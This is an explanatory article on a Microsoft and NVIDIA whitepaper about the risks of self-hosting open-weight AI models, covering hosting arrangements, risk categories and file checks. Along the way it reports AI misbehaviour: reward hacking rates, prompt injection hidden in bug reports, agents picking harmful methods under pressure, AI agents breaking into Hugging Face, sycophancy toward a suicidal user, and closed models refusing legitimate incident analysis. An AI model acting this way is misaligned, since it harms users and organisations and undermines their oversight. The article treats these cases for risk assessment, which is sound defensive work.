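# The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on the risks of open-weight models

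## What did Microsoft and NVIDIA publish about open-weight models?

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published a joint whitepaper on the risks of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its central warning is that companies that run these models themselves may have to set up their own safety and security controls, which an AI provider would otherwise supply, according to Help Net Security's news article about the paper, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

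Michael Scovetta, a Partner Security Assurance Manager at Microsoft, announced the paper on the company's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). The paper is intended for companies that want to use a model rather than the laboratories that train one. It comes with a risk taxonomy, a structured list that names and defines 30 types of risk in five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias). The two companies keep the list on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can propose revisions. The paper is the first in a planned series, and later papers will cover the systems and applications that companies build around a model.

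The list goes by two names. *Toward a safer future* (2026), the article in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a safety ranking of models on 1 December, uses the name "Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy". Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* uses "Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy". The Artificial Analysis article also credits 24 supporting organisations besides Microsoft and NVIDIA, including Cisco, Hugging Face and MITRE.

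### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts billions of weights, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. The US standards agency NIST defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs", as quoted in the Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

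With a closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, only the developer and hosts it chooses have the file containing the model's weights, and customers send requests to an online service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file. For example, a bank in London can download GLM-5.3, a current model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and inspect, change and run it without Z.ai knowing. Publication is also irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that others have made.

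Open source requires releasing a model's training data and the full method used to build it, as well as its weights, as Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. The Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, meet that standard. Everyday usage is looser. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts a model as open source if its source code is public, and describes the Chinese model Kimi as both open-weight and open-source. A company can test how an open-weight model behaves as often as it likes, but in most cases it cannot look up what data the model learned from.

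A published model also comes with a licence, and the terms vary. The Apache 2.0 licence generally allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, as long as the user keeps the required notices.

People who hold the weights commonly change them in one of three ways:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own code or contracts.
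- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one file, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, in the hope of keeping some of the abilities of each.
- Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, and a model with 100 billion weights shrinks from about 100 gigabytes to about 50 when its owner goes from the first to the second.

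Quantization is routine in business. David Abitbol, who runs AI infrastructure at the digital bank Revolut, advises other companies to use four-bit formats instead of eight-bit ones. Abitbol says this saves about 40% of the capacity of the GPUs, the chips that do a model's arithmetic (Xataka reported the talk in *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*). All three techniques produce a file that differs from the one the original developer tested, and Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that these techniques can weaken a model's protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks.

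### Why companies run these models

Companies seem to be turning to open-weight models mostly to limit their AI bills. In *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, published by Reuters on 12 November 2026, Marchandon reported on a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini of 500 executives in 10 countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to increase their use of open-weight models over the next year. About 59% had spent significantly more on AI than they had expected or budgeted for, by 24% on average. According to Capgemini, open-weight tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure usage) cost 87% less than closed ones. Half of the executives would still keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost.

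Capgemini also reported that open-weight models handled 72% of September traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, but accounted for only 27% of spending. If both shares describe OpenRouter and traffic means tokens, they imply a price gap of about 86%, which is close to the 87% figure. The warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA is about companies that self-host, meaning they run the model on infrastructure they control. The 72% does not include self-hosted use, because OpenRouter customers send requests to somebody else's computers, whether the model is open or closed.

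Attitudes appear to have shifted. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reported that three-quarters of the 1,607 executives in an earlier Capgemini survey, from June 2025, preferred proprietary models. But that survey asked about preferences, while the newer one asked about plans, and an executive could prefer a closed model while planning to buy less of it.

Revolut is the case that comes up most often. In April 2026 it began hosting GLM-5.1 itself, and it later moved to GLM-5.3. It made GLM the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools became the exception. Abitbol told a conference in New York that the bank's spending on running AI models for coding had fallen by about 90% in less than a year. The average cost is now 30 cents per million tokens, roughly a tenth of what Revolut had paid Anthropic and OpenAI.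 These are Revolut's own numbers, which The Register published on 3 November and Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* examined in more detail.

The 90% figure excludes the costs of cloud services, staff and monitoring, according to a StartupHub.ai analysis cited by Digitalic, and Abitbol did not make clear whether Revolut owns or rents its 56 NVIDIA GPUs. The model needs about 380 gigabytes of GPU memory before anyone uses it, plus an estimated 6 to 26 gigabytes per user, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. Skilled labour adds to the cost. In June the system took more than 10 seconds to respond at four requests per second, and the bank's engineers had to retune it before the same chips could handle over eight requests per second with response times under 1.8 seconds. A company without such engineers would probably save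 less. Abitbol also spoke at a Berlin conference organised by NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have also confirmed that they run production work on Chinese open-weight models for 60% to 90% less than American alternatives cost, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* (July 2026). Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that customers may shift to cheaper options, including open-weight models.

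Companies also choose open-weight models to keep control of their data, which may matter more than price to a bank or a hospital. The law firm Cooley points out in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that customers of a provider-hosted model must send their prompts and data to a third party, whereas an open-weight model can run entirely on systems the company controls. Revolut's engineers use a Chinese model, but their code and questions never reach Z.ai. Abitbol considers this better for privacy than sending code to OpenAI or Anthropic.

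Downloaded weights also stay the same until the company using them makes a change. A company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own documents does not want the provider to replace it overnight with one that formats its answers differently. The Entrepreneur contributor who makes this case concedes that outputs can still vary with quantization, the software that runs the model, the prompts and the settings. However, the company decides when those change.

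An export-control directive in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on a single supplier. The US Department of Commerce used it to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers lost the company's most advanced models for almost three weeks, until 1 July. No government or vendor can cut off a model in that way when a company runs it on its own servers. A provider's rules can also hinder legitimate work. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts thousands of models, closed models refused to help its staff analyse the attack because they could not tell investigators from intruders. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure to go through more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

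### What the two companies claim

Microsoft and NVIDIA write that companies using open-weight models "may have to" supply controls, depending on how they obtain and run the model. The provider of a closed-weight model often supplies guardrails and watches for security problems, whereas an open-weight model often comes as a file without these protections. A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service may get some protections with it, but one that downloads the file has to check which protections are missing.

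The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper states that "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." The model, its use and the safeguards around it all matter. Scovetta adds that open and closed models can share many of the same underlying risks, and that the deployment determines how those risks materialise. A closed model with a company's passwords and permission to send payments can do much more damage than a downloaded model that sorts public press releases and has no access to anything else.

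Some people hold a stronger view. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The companies on both sides have a stake in the debate. Anthropic sells closed models, while Microsoft and NVIDIA signed an open letter in July 2026 against restricting open ones. Microsoft and NVIDIA also belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA founded that month.

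Cappos is right that a person who holds the weights can remove the model's safety behaviour, which is a serious problem when that person is a criminal. This is less relevant to a company that runs the model itself, because its staff or customers only send requests to a system it controls. Such a company has more reason to worry that somebody else altered the file before it arrived, or that its own fine-tuning did damage nobody noticed.

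The test results also support the view that open-weight models are often, but not always, less safe than closed ones. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan published a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, and found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Several open-weight models were also among the worst for reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. Yet two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at rates of 50.9% and 62.8%, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also closed (figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). A buyer can therefore infer very little about whether a model will cheat from the fact that it is closed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on closed models,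 made by OpenAI.

The paper therefore advises a company to use digital signatures (cryptographic marks that reveal any later change) to check where a model file came from and whether it matches the one the developer published, before testing how the model behaves. If the file has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. After deployment, it should watch for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new forms of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. It should also keep several layers of protection outside the weights, such as input filters, output moderation, access limits and human oversight, because it can update those quickly, whereas retraining the weights may take too long to counter a new threat.

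## Which controls does a company take over when it runs a model itself?

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's software fetches the order record and adds it to the question, and a language model writes the reply. The shop could reach a closed-weight model through an online service, rent an open-weight model from a cloud provider, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The third choice leaves the shop with the most work, for the reason Microsoft and NVIDIA give in their main argument.

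According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. A bad reply from a shop's customer-service assistant might annoy a customer if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours, but it can give a stranger somebody's home address if the assistant can read order records.

A provider that runs the model can add safeguards because every request passes through its computers. It can record requests, block harmful ones, limit how many requests a customer sends per minute, and close the account of anyone who keeps misusing the service. A company that downloads the model gets only the safe behaviour the developer trained into it.

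The developer also cannot make the shop rebuild the missing safeguards. Once other people hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to a passage of the paper quoted by Help Net Security. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, likewise said in 2024 that developers who publish weights cannot control or see what users do with them.

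A company that runs a model itself has to arrange whatever protection its use requires. It does not have to copy everything a provider offers, because an assistant with access to order records needs a lot of protection, while one that only gives opening hours may need very little. Scovetta advises working out what the model is for, what could go wrong in that use, and which evidence and controls the company therefore needs.

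### One assistant under three arrangements

Microsoft sells access to both closed and open-weight models through Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud for running AI, and publishes what it does for each.

If the shop buys an OpenAI model there, Microsoft checks prompts and replies for harmful content in real time and also looks for patterns of misuse. If it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the shop's conversations for review, usually by AI models and sometimes by its own employees, and it can limit or suspend the shop's access. Customers need Microsoft's approval to change the filters or the monitoring. OpenAI is not involved, because Microsoft runs the model on its own servers and does not pass the prompts on. The controls on a closed model can therefore come from a host that did not develop it.

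Microsoft's filtering and abuse monitoring also cover some open-weight models. *Microsoft Foundry Models*, an online guide, lists DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and several of Meta's Llama models among those that Microsoft sells directly, and the safeguards apply to the models in that group. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without a filter, but a company that uses them through Microsoft gets much the same protection as one that uses an OpenAI model. Open-weight models can therefore come with provider safeguards, contrary to a common belief. This fits the paper's narrower claim that the controls a company must supply depend on how it obtains and runs the model.

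However, renting a model does not guarantee a filter. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced Managed Compute, which runs thousands of open-weight models from Hugging Face on Microsoft's GPUs. The preview version, which Microsoft does not recommend for production use, has no built-in content filtering. Microsoft tells customers who want filtering to call a separate service from their own software. It describes its abuse monitoring as a feature of the models it sells directly, so a shop on Managed Compute should probably assume that nobody else is looking for misuse. The service automatically reports the number of calls, response times and tokens, which would show that the assistant had slowed down but not that it had given out an address.

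The shop could easily lose the filter by accident. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) presents the new service's use of the same web address, login and programming tools as the rest of Foundry as a convenience. Once the shop has set up a Managed Compute model, its programmers can switch to it by changing a name in their code. If they switch from a model that Microsoft sells directly, that edit also removes the built-in filtering. Customers can also lose the filter in the older "classic" version of Foundry. Microsoft lets them turn it off there for an individual hosted model, and it does not run if programmers connect through an interface it doesn't work with, unless they add it themselves.

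Sometimes a third company is involved. Microsoft offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, through the hosting company Fireworks. Either Microsoft or Fireworks manages the conversation session, depending on which interface the shop's programmers choose. The shop would need to find out which company filters the messages and which stores them.

If the shop downloads the weights and runs them itself, it takes on all of this work. According to Microsoft's announcement, a company that hosts an open model usually has to obtain GPUs, set up the software that manages them, arrange networking and logins, choose a program to run the model, fix security flaws as they appear and build its own monitoring. It also has to handle content filtering and abuse monitoring. Microsoft has an interest in making self-hosting sound difficult because it earns money when customers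 run models on Azure, as The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points out. But the list is believable. Revolut's engineers, for example, had to retune their system before it could handle a modest load.

A company that runs a model itself may also lose legal protection. Many providers of hosted models promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers, such as claims that a model's output infringes a copyright. Cooley warns that a company hosting its own model may have no such protection, including against claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers.

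The table applies Microsoft's arrangements to the shop. "Provider" means Microsoft in both of the first two columns.

| Control | Closed-weight model, online | Open-weight model, hosted | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checks | Provider | Provider, but not for every model | Shop |
| Content filtering | Provider | Provider for models it sells directly; shop on Managed Compute | Shop |
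| Abuse monitoring | Provider | Provider for models it sells directly; probably shop on Managed Compute | Shop |
| Access | Provider runs the login system and can suspend the shop; shop decides which staff and programs get in | Same as for the closed model | Shop |
| Logging | Provider keeps conversations it selects for human review; shop keeps its own records | Provider counts traffic; shop records conversations | Shop |
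| Updates | Provider, including when old versions retire | Provider updates the software; shop can choose the model version | Shop |
| Incident response | Provider for the service; shop for the assistant and its data | Same as for the closed model | Shop |

Suppose a customer reports on a Saturday night that the assistant has shown them another person's order. In all three cases, the shop has to cut off the assistant's access to the order records, find out who else saw the wrong data and tell the people affected. If the cause is a flaw in the software that runs the model, Microsoft has to fix it in the first two cases, but in the third the shop needs someone on call who can fix it.

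### What Microsoft checks before it hosts a model

Few shops employ anyone who can inspect a model file, so file checks are probably among the more valuable services a host can offer. Microsoft described its own checks in March 2025. It runs each model inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the model from the rest of the cloud, and does not assume that software running there is safe. The model's developer has no connection to that machine, so when the shop uses a DeepSeek model on Azure, DeepSeek does not receive the shop's customer orders.

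Before release, Microsoft also scans what it calls its "highest-visibility models" for hidden malware, security flaws, backdoors, and signs of file corruption or tampering with the model's layers. For DeepSeek R1, teams of experts also examined the source code and attacked the system to find weaknesses. Customers can see on a model's catalogue page whether Microsoft has scanned it.

Many models may get less attention than that. The catalogue contains more than 10,000 open-source and partner models and grows by about 50 a month. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* warns that the company does not scan all of them. Microsoft also acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action, and tells customers to base their trust above all on their opinion of the model's provider.

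The backdoor scan may not cover every kind of backdoor. Microsoft's examples are models that run arbitrary code or make network calls. A scan of this kind could easily miss a model trained to reveal an address whenever a customer typed a secret phrase, because that model would do neither.

Models from Hugging Face go through a newer procedure, which Hugging Face (2026) describes in five steps:

1. The two companies pick popular models that businesses are likely to want.
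2. They review each model's licence and look for code that would run when the model loads. They fix or exclude any model that needs untrusted code.
3. Microsoft builds the software that runs the models, scans it for known flaws and signs it.
4. Microsoft copies the weights into its own storage and checks them against the model's published description.
5. Microsoft tests whether each combination of model, software and chip accepts requests in the right format, and how fast it responds.

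These steps could stop a file that attacks the server it runs on. They also let the shop run the model on a private network, because its system never has to contact Hugging Face. But no step in this description tests whether the model gives harmful or false answers, so a model that passes all five could still wrongly tell customers that they have a year to return their shoes.

The virtual machine protects Microsoft and its other customers from a bad model, but it doesn't protect the order records that the shop sends to the model, because those are inside the machine too. Microsoft advises customers using the classic version of Foundry to restrict the model's network connections, which makes it harder for data to leak out.

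### What the shop must do in every case

The shop has to decide which orders the assistant should be able to read, because no provider can. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page for customers, separates the AI platform from the application a company builds on it and from the way people use that application. The platform includes the model and any built-in filters. Whether the weights are open or closed, the shop has to decide which data sources the application connects to, what its staff may use it for and who supervises it.

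For a shop's assistant that handles order records, limits on what it can see and do may matter more than the content filter. Microsoft's default filters look for content such as hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm. A polite message with another customer's address in it contains none of those and would probably get through. The shop would be safer if its software fetched only the logged-in customer's orders, because the model cannot reveal a record it never received. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the shop could cap the amount or have an employee approve each one.

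The shop also has to do its own testing. Microsoft tells customers to test a model as part of their complete system and to check both that it is secure and that it suits their purpose. The shop's staff could pose as another customer and ask for that person's order, demand a refund after the deadline, or ask about a late parcel in every language their customers speak. A general safety test would not show whether the assistant knows the returns policy.

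The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026) argues that responsibility for harm should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices. Developers control a model's training and release, while the companies that build products with it control permissions and deployment. By this standard, a shop that gave its assistant every customer's records could not blame a leak entirely on the model's developer, even if a better model would have kept the records private.

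### What self-hosting gives in return

Privacy is the clearest gain. With an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft employees may read conversations that its monitoring has flagged. If the shop chooses the "Global" option, Microsoft may process prompts in any region where it runs the model. A provider under US jurisdiction may have to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand, as Entrepreneur notes. A shop that runs the model on its own servers avoids all three, but it loses the reviewers who might have noticed someone misusing the assistant, and it still has to protect those servers from intruders.

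Self-hosting also lets the shop keep a version of a model for as long as it likes, whereas Microsoft may retire older models from its catalogue when newer ones arrive. Managed Compute lets customers choose a particular version and stay with it, but Microsoft automatically updates the software that runs the model, which can also change the answers. A shop with its own servers can keep both the model and the software fixed, but it has to install security fixes itself. If it puts them off to keep the answers stable, it leaves known flaws open to attackers.

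A company can inspect a model whose weights are published without self-hosting the version its customers use. It could download the model, study it on an office machine and rent the same model from Microsoft for its customers. Microsoft says that Managed Compute serves the same model the community publishes, and that test results carry over. The company should still repeat its most important tests on the rented version, because Microsoft's preset settings determine the quantization and how much text the model can take in at once.

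Self-hosting may not save money on hardware. Microsoft charges $7.91 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Managed Compute, or about $5,700 for a month of continuous use, and says this is the same price as in an ordinary rented machine. A company running its model on rented Azure machines would therefore pay about the same for the GPUs and have to do the maintenance itself. Self-hosting makes more financial sense for a company that already owns GPUs or can rent them more cheaply elsewhere, and has enough work to keep them busy.

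## Which risks does the paper name?

The Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy is meant as a starting point for companies that have to supply their own controls and need to know what could go wrong. Artificial Analysis has published the names of 15 of the taxonomy's 30 risk types but no definitions, so the explanations below use the usual meaning of each term.

### The five categories

The cybersecurity category includes offensive cyber, malicious tool calls and safety policy extraction. Offensive cyber means helping someone attack computers, for example by writing malware. A tool call is an instruction from the model to another program, such as one that deletes files or sends email, and it is malicious if it does damage or gives something to an attacker. Safety policy extraction means getting a model to reveal the rules that determine what it refuses. Knowing these rules can help someone get around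 them. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot discusses lethal doses only with nurses can claim to be a nurse.

Under data protection, Artificial Analysis lists disclosure of personally identifiable information (PII), such as a customer's name and address, along with training data disclosure and model theft. Training data disclosure happens when a model repeats text from its training data. A company that downloads a model cannot change the original training data, but it decides what to use for fine-tuning. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its clients' contracts, employees who are not allowed to open those files, or even outsiders, might still get the model to quote the contracts. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) lists model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model to its training data, among the attacks that can expose personal information.

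Model theft means copying a model without permission, either by stealing the file or by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The law firm faces this risk because its fine-tuned version is not public, even though anyone can download the original model. A thief who took the fine-tuned version would also get whatever it had memorised from the contracts.

The content category covers self-harm, child safety, non-consensual sexual imagery (such as fake nude pictures of real people) and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons.

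The human-AI interaction risks in the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper include deception, dark patterns and sycophancy. A dark pattern is a design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a subscription page might hide the cancel button, or a chatbot might make users feel guilty when they try to end a conversation. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) presents a taxonomy of such designs, so this single entry in the list can cover many of them. Sycophancy means pleasing or agreeing with users too much, even when their ideas are wrong or dangerous, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A sycophantic model might agree with a user who insists that antibiotics cure flu.

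The two published examples of bias are AI profiling and marginalization. In EU data protection law, profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or their performance at work, from their data. AI profiling probably means using a model to do much the same. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's AI Act prohibits using profiling or a personality assessment alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Marginalization means treating a group of people as less important, for instance by giving worse answers to questions about a minority's religion.

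These categories group risks by subject, not by who gets hurt. Offensive cyber mostly harms outsiders, a malicious tool call can harm the company that runs the model, and sycophancy harms the user. A company has to work out for itself whom its system could harm.

### A coding agent

Scovetta advises starting from how the model will be used, so the same model gets a different assessment for each use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) points out that invented facts are a serious problem if the model summarises search results, but may not matter at all if it suggests ideas for a short story. The company describes the use, picks the relevant risks from the list, decides what evidence it needs about each, chooses controls and writes down the risks that remain.

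Suppose a software company downloads a model and runs it as a coding agent that only its engineers use. The agent can read and edit the company's code, read bug reports from customers, install software from the internet and run commands on the engineers' machines.

That description makes most of the content category a low priority, because an engineer who wanted help with a chemical weapon could download the same model at home, where the employer's controls wouldn't apply.

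Malicious tool calls are probably the most serious risk, because strangers can write text that the agent will read. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, such as a line in a bug report telling the agent to send the company's passwords to a web address. iAfrica reported that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions. This is a problem for coding agents, which read code constantly.

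The company's assessment might look like this:

| Risk | Evidence to collect | Controls | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool calls | Hide instructions in test bug reports and count how often the agent obeys | Run the agent on an isolated machine, block unknown web addresses, have an engineer approve risky commands | Engineers who approve commands without reading them |
| PII disclosure | Put invented customers in a test database and search the agent's output for them | Keep the real customer database out of the agent's reach | Real names in old bug reports |
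| Training data disclosure, if the company fine-tunes the model on its own code | Ask the model for code from restricted projects | Leave those projects out of the fine-tuning | Passages that nobody thought to ask for |
| Offensive cyber | Check whether the agent helps the security team test the company's own software, and whether it helps attack anyone else's | Limit such work to the security team and keep records | An employee who misuses that access |

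A company with the necessary skills could also change the model. NVIDIA suggests assessing a model's risks, training it further to reduce the weaknesses and then assessing it again, according to IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*.

The last column, for remaining risks, is easy to neglect. Somebody should decide whether the company can accept each one, and put a name and a review date next to it. If the developer did not sign the model file, the file's integrity belongs in this column too, because the paper advises recording it as an open risk. The company should also note which version of the taxonomy it used, since the list on GitHub can change.

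Google's own risk list could help divide up the work. For each risk, it lists controls and who can apply them. These are "model creators", who train or develop models, "model consumers", who build products with them, or both. For example, Google assigns creators the risk of data poisoning, which is tampering with the data used for training or retraining. A company that downloads a model is a consumer, but by Google's definition it seems to become a creator too once it fine-tunes the model. It would then have to check its own fine-tuning examples for tampering.

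### A health chatbot

Now suppose a health charity puts the same model on its public website to answer questions about symptoms and medicines. The chatbot can read the charity's own pages but cannot run commands or send messages, so there is almost no risk of malicious tool calls. However, anyone can write to it, including children and people in crisis, and they may act on what it tells them.

Self-harm therefore moves from near the bottom of the list to the top. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, claim in a lawsuit that ChatGPT confirmed their son's suicidal thoughts and helped write a suicide note. OpenAI acknowledged the seriousness of the case and said that its next model handled mental health crises better, according to Techzine. The case also shows why the charity should assess self-harm and sycophancy together, since a habit of agreeing with the user,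 which is merely annoying in a coding agent, can be deadly when the user is suicidal.

The charity could ask clinicians to play worried or desperate users for dozens of messages, since short tests may make the model seem safer than it is. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and safeguards for people in crisis might too. As a control outside the weights, a separate program could check each message for signs of crisis, show a helpline number and offer to connect the user to a person.

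Refusing more often would not make this chatbot safe. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed some pills needs to know at once whether the dose is dangerous, but that question can look much like one from somebody planning a poisoning. The charity has to test whether the chatbot wrongly refuses or wrongly helps people.

The charity also has to worry about wrong answers. None of the 15 published risk types obviously covers unintentional errors (deception usually implies something closer to intent), although some of the other 15 may. In joint tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but invented more facts. Those models are old now, but the charity still has to choose between a chatbot that declines more often and one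 that makes more errors. It would probably prefer one that says it does not know and gives a pharmacist's number.

Data protection risks also differ. The coding agent's owner worries about secrets the agent can read, while the charity's users type in their own secrets, such as a pregnancy or an HIV test. The charity could delete conversations after a few days, but it would then have less evidence if somebody complained. Using the conversations to guess who was pregnant and show them advertisements would be AI profiling. To check for marginalization, the charity could ask the model the same questions in every language its users speak and have clinicians compare the answers.

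Published scores won't help the charity much with several of these risks. Artificial Analysis left bias and manipulation out of its safety ranking because the right response is a matter of judgment, and it left out data privacy because so much depends on context. The charity has to decide what counts as a good answer before it can test models on these risks.

### How other lists differ

IBM's list of AI risks has a wider scope. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents it as a catalogue for generative AI and machine learning in general, with a description and a reason for concern for each risk. The online version, IBM's *AI risk atlas*, groups risks partly by when they arise, such as while a model processes a request or in its output. It also marks whether generative AI created a risk or only made an older one worse.

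Some of IBM's entries closely resemble those of Microsoft and NVIDIA. IBM's "prompt leaking", where a model reveals its hidden instructions, overlaps with safety policy extraction, and its "extraction attack" is a form of model theft. *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows that IBM also includes the carbon emissions and water use of large models, which have no obvious place in Microsoft and NVIDIA's five categories. The same guide links IBM's entries to matching ones in other lists, including NIST's, so a company that already reports its risks under one of those lists may find IBM's more convenient. A company that only wants to know what a model might do wrong could start with Microsoft and NVIDIA's shorter list.

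Z.ai, the maker of GLM, and the safety organisation Concordia AI took a different approach in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ask which dangers become worse when a developer publishes the weights of one of the most capable models. They name four misuse risks:

- Developers can no longer see how people use the model.
- Criminals and other attackers with enough money and expertise can adapt it.
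- Anyone who strips out its safety features can pass the altered version on.
- Nobody can make users label what it produces as AI-generated.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also describe two kinds of accident. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to all the products built on it. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for all its customers at once, but a correction to an open-weight model reaches only the companies that install it, so the software company with the coding agent has to watch for new versions.

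Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, and systemic risks, which affect a whole society or economy. Their reason is that there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes either risk worse than keeping the weights private. They promise to add both if such evidence appears.

This claim is about the difference that openness makes, so the omission doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the authors some support, because the agents responsible ran on closed models. But the authors also point out that a developer cannot take back published weights or force anyone to install a correction. If a published model turned out to be hard to control, both facts would make the problem harder to contain. That seems reason enough to list the risk now and mark the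 evidence as weak. Loss of control is also missing from the 15 published names in the Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy, where the closest entries are malicious tool calls and deception.

### What a company cannot get from a list

A list of risks does not show how likely each one is or how much harm it would do to a company. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), another catalogue, warns that its entries are not all equally likely or severe and that users must assess both for their own situation. IBM's *What is model risk management?* likewise describes identifying risks first, then ranking them by probability and severity.

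The probability of harm depends heavily on how a model is used. Suppose a model reveals somebody's personal details in one conversation out of 10,000. A public chatbot with 50,000 conversations a month would do this about five times a month, while an internal tool with 500 would do it about once every 20 months. Test scores do not always help with such estimates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for better ways to express results as probabilities and for a clear account of what tests cannot measure.

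Severity also involves a value judgment. The charity might reasonably decide that one missed suicide risk is worse than a thousand needless referrals to a helpline, but it cannot get that ratio from a taxonomy.

Lists also tend to miss failures that arise only when a model can use tools. For example, the coding agent might read a settings file to find out why a test fails, copy the file into a report and upload the report to a website where outside contractors can see it. Each step is normal for a programmer, but if the file contains a password, the agent has exposed it to the contractors. Snyk, a security company that sells tools for finding such problems, makes a similar point about tests. Its *How We Evaluate Model Risk* argues that grading only an agent's next tool call misses harm that comes three steps later, through a different tool or as a side effect.

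*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes an experiment that gave AI agents a choice between a safe method that kept failing and a harmful one that worked. On average, the agents chose the harmful method 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. When the researchers gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model had information about what the tools would do. Newer models may do better, but a company that only asked o4-mini whether it would take a dangerous shortcut would have learned little about how it behaved when given the tools.

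The software company should therefore test its agent with the tools and permissions it will have in daily use, and repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool. If the company later lets the agent publish code without an engineer's review, it will need new evidence for the malicious tool calls row in its table, even though the model's weights have not changed.

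## How can a company check that a model file is genuine and safe to load?

A company that tests a model also needs to know which model it has tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a file's origin first, which they sum up as "establish provenance before behavior". Help Net Security quotes their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

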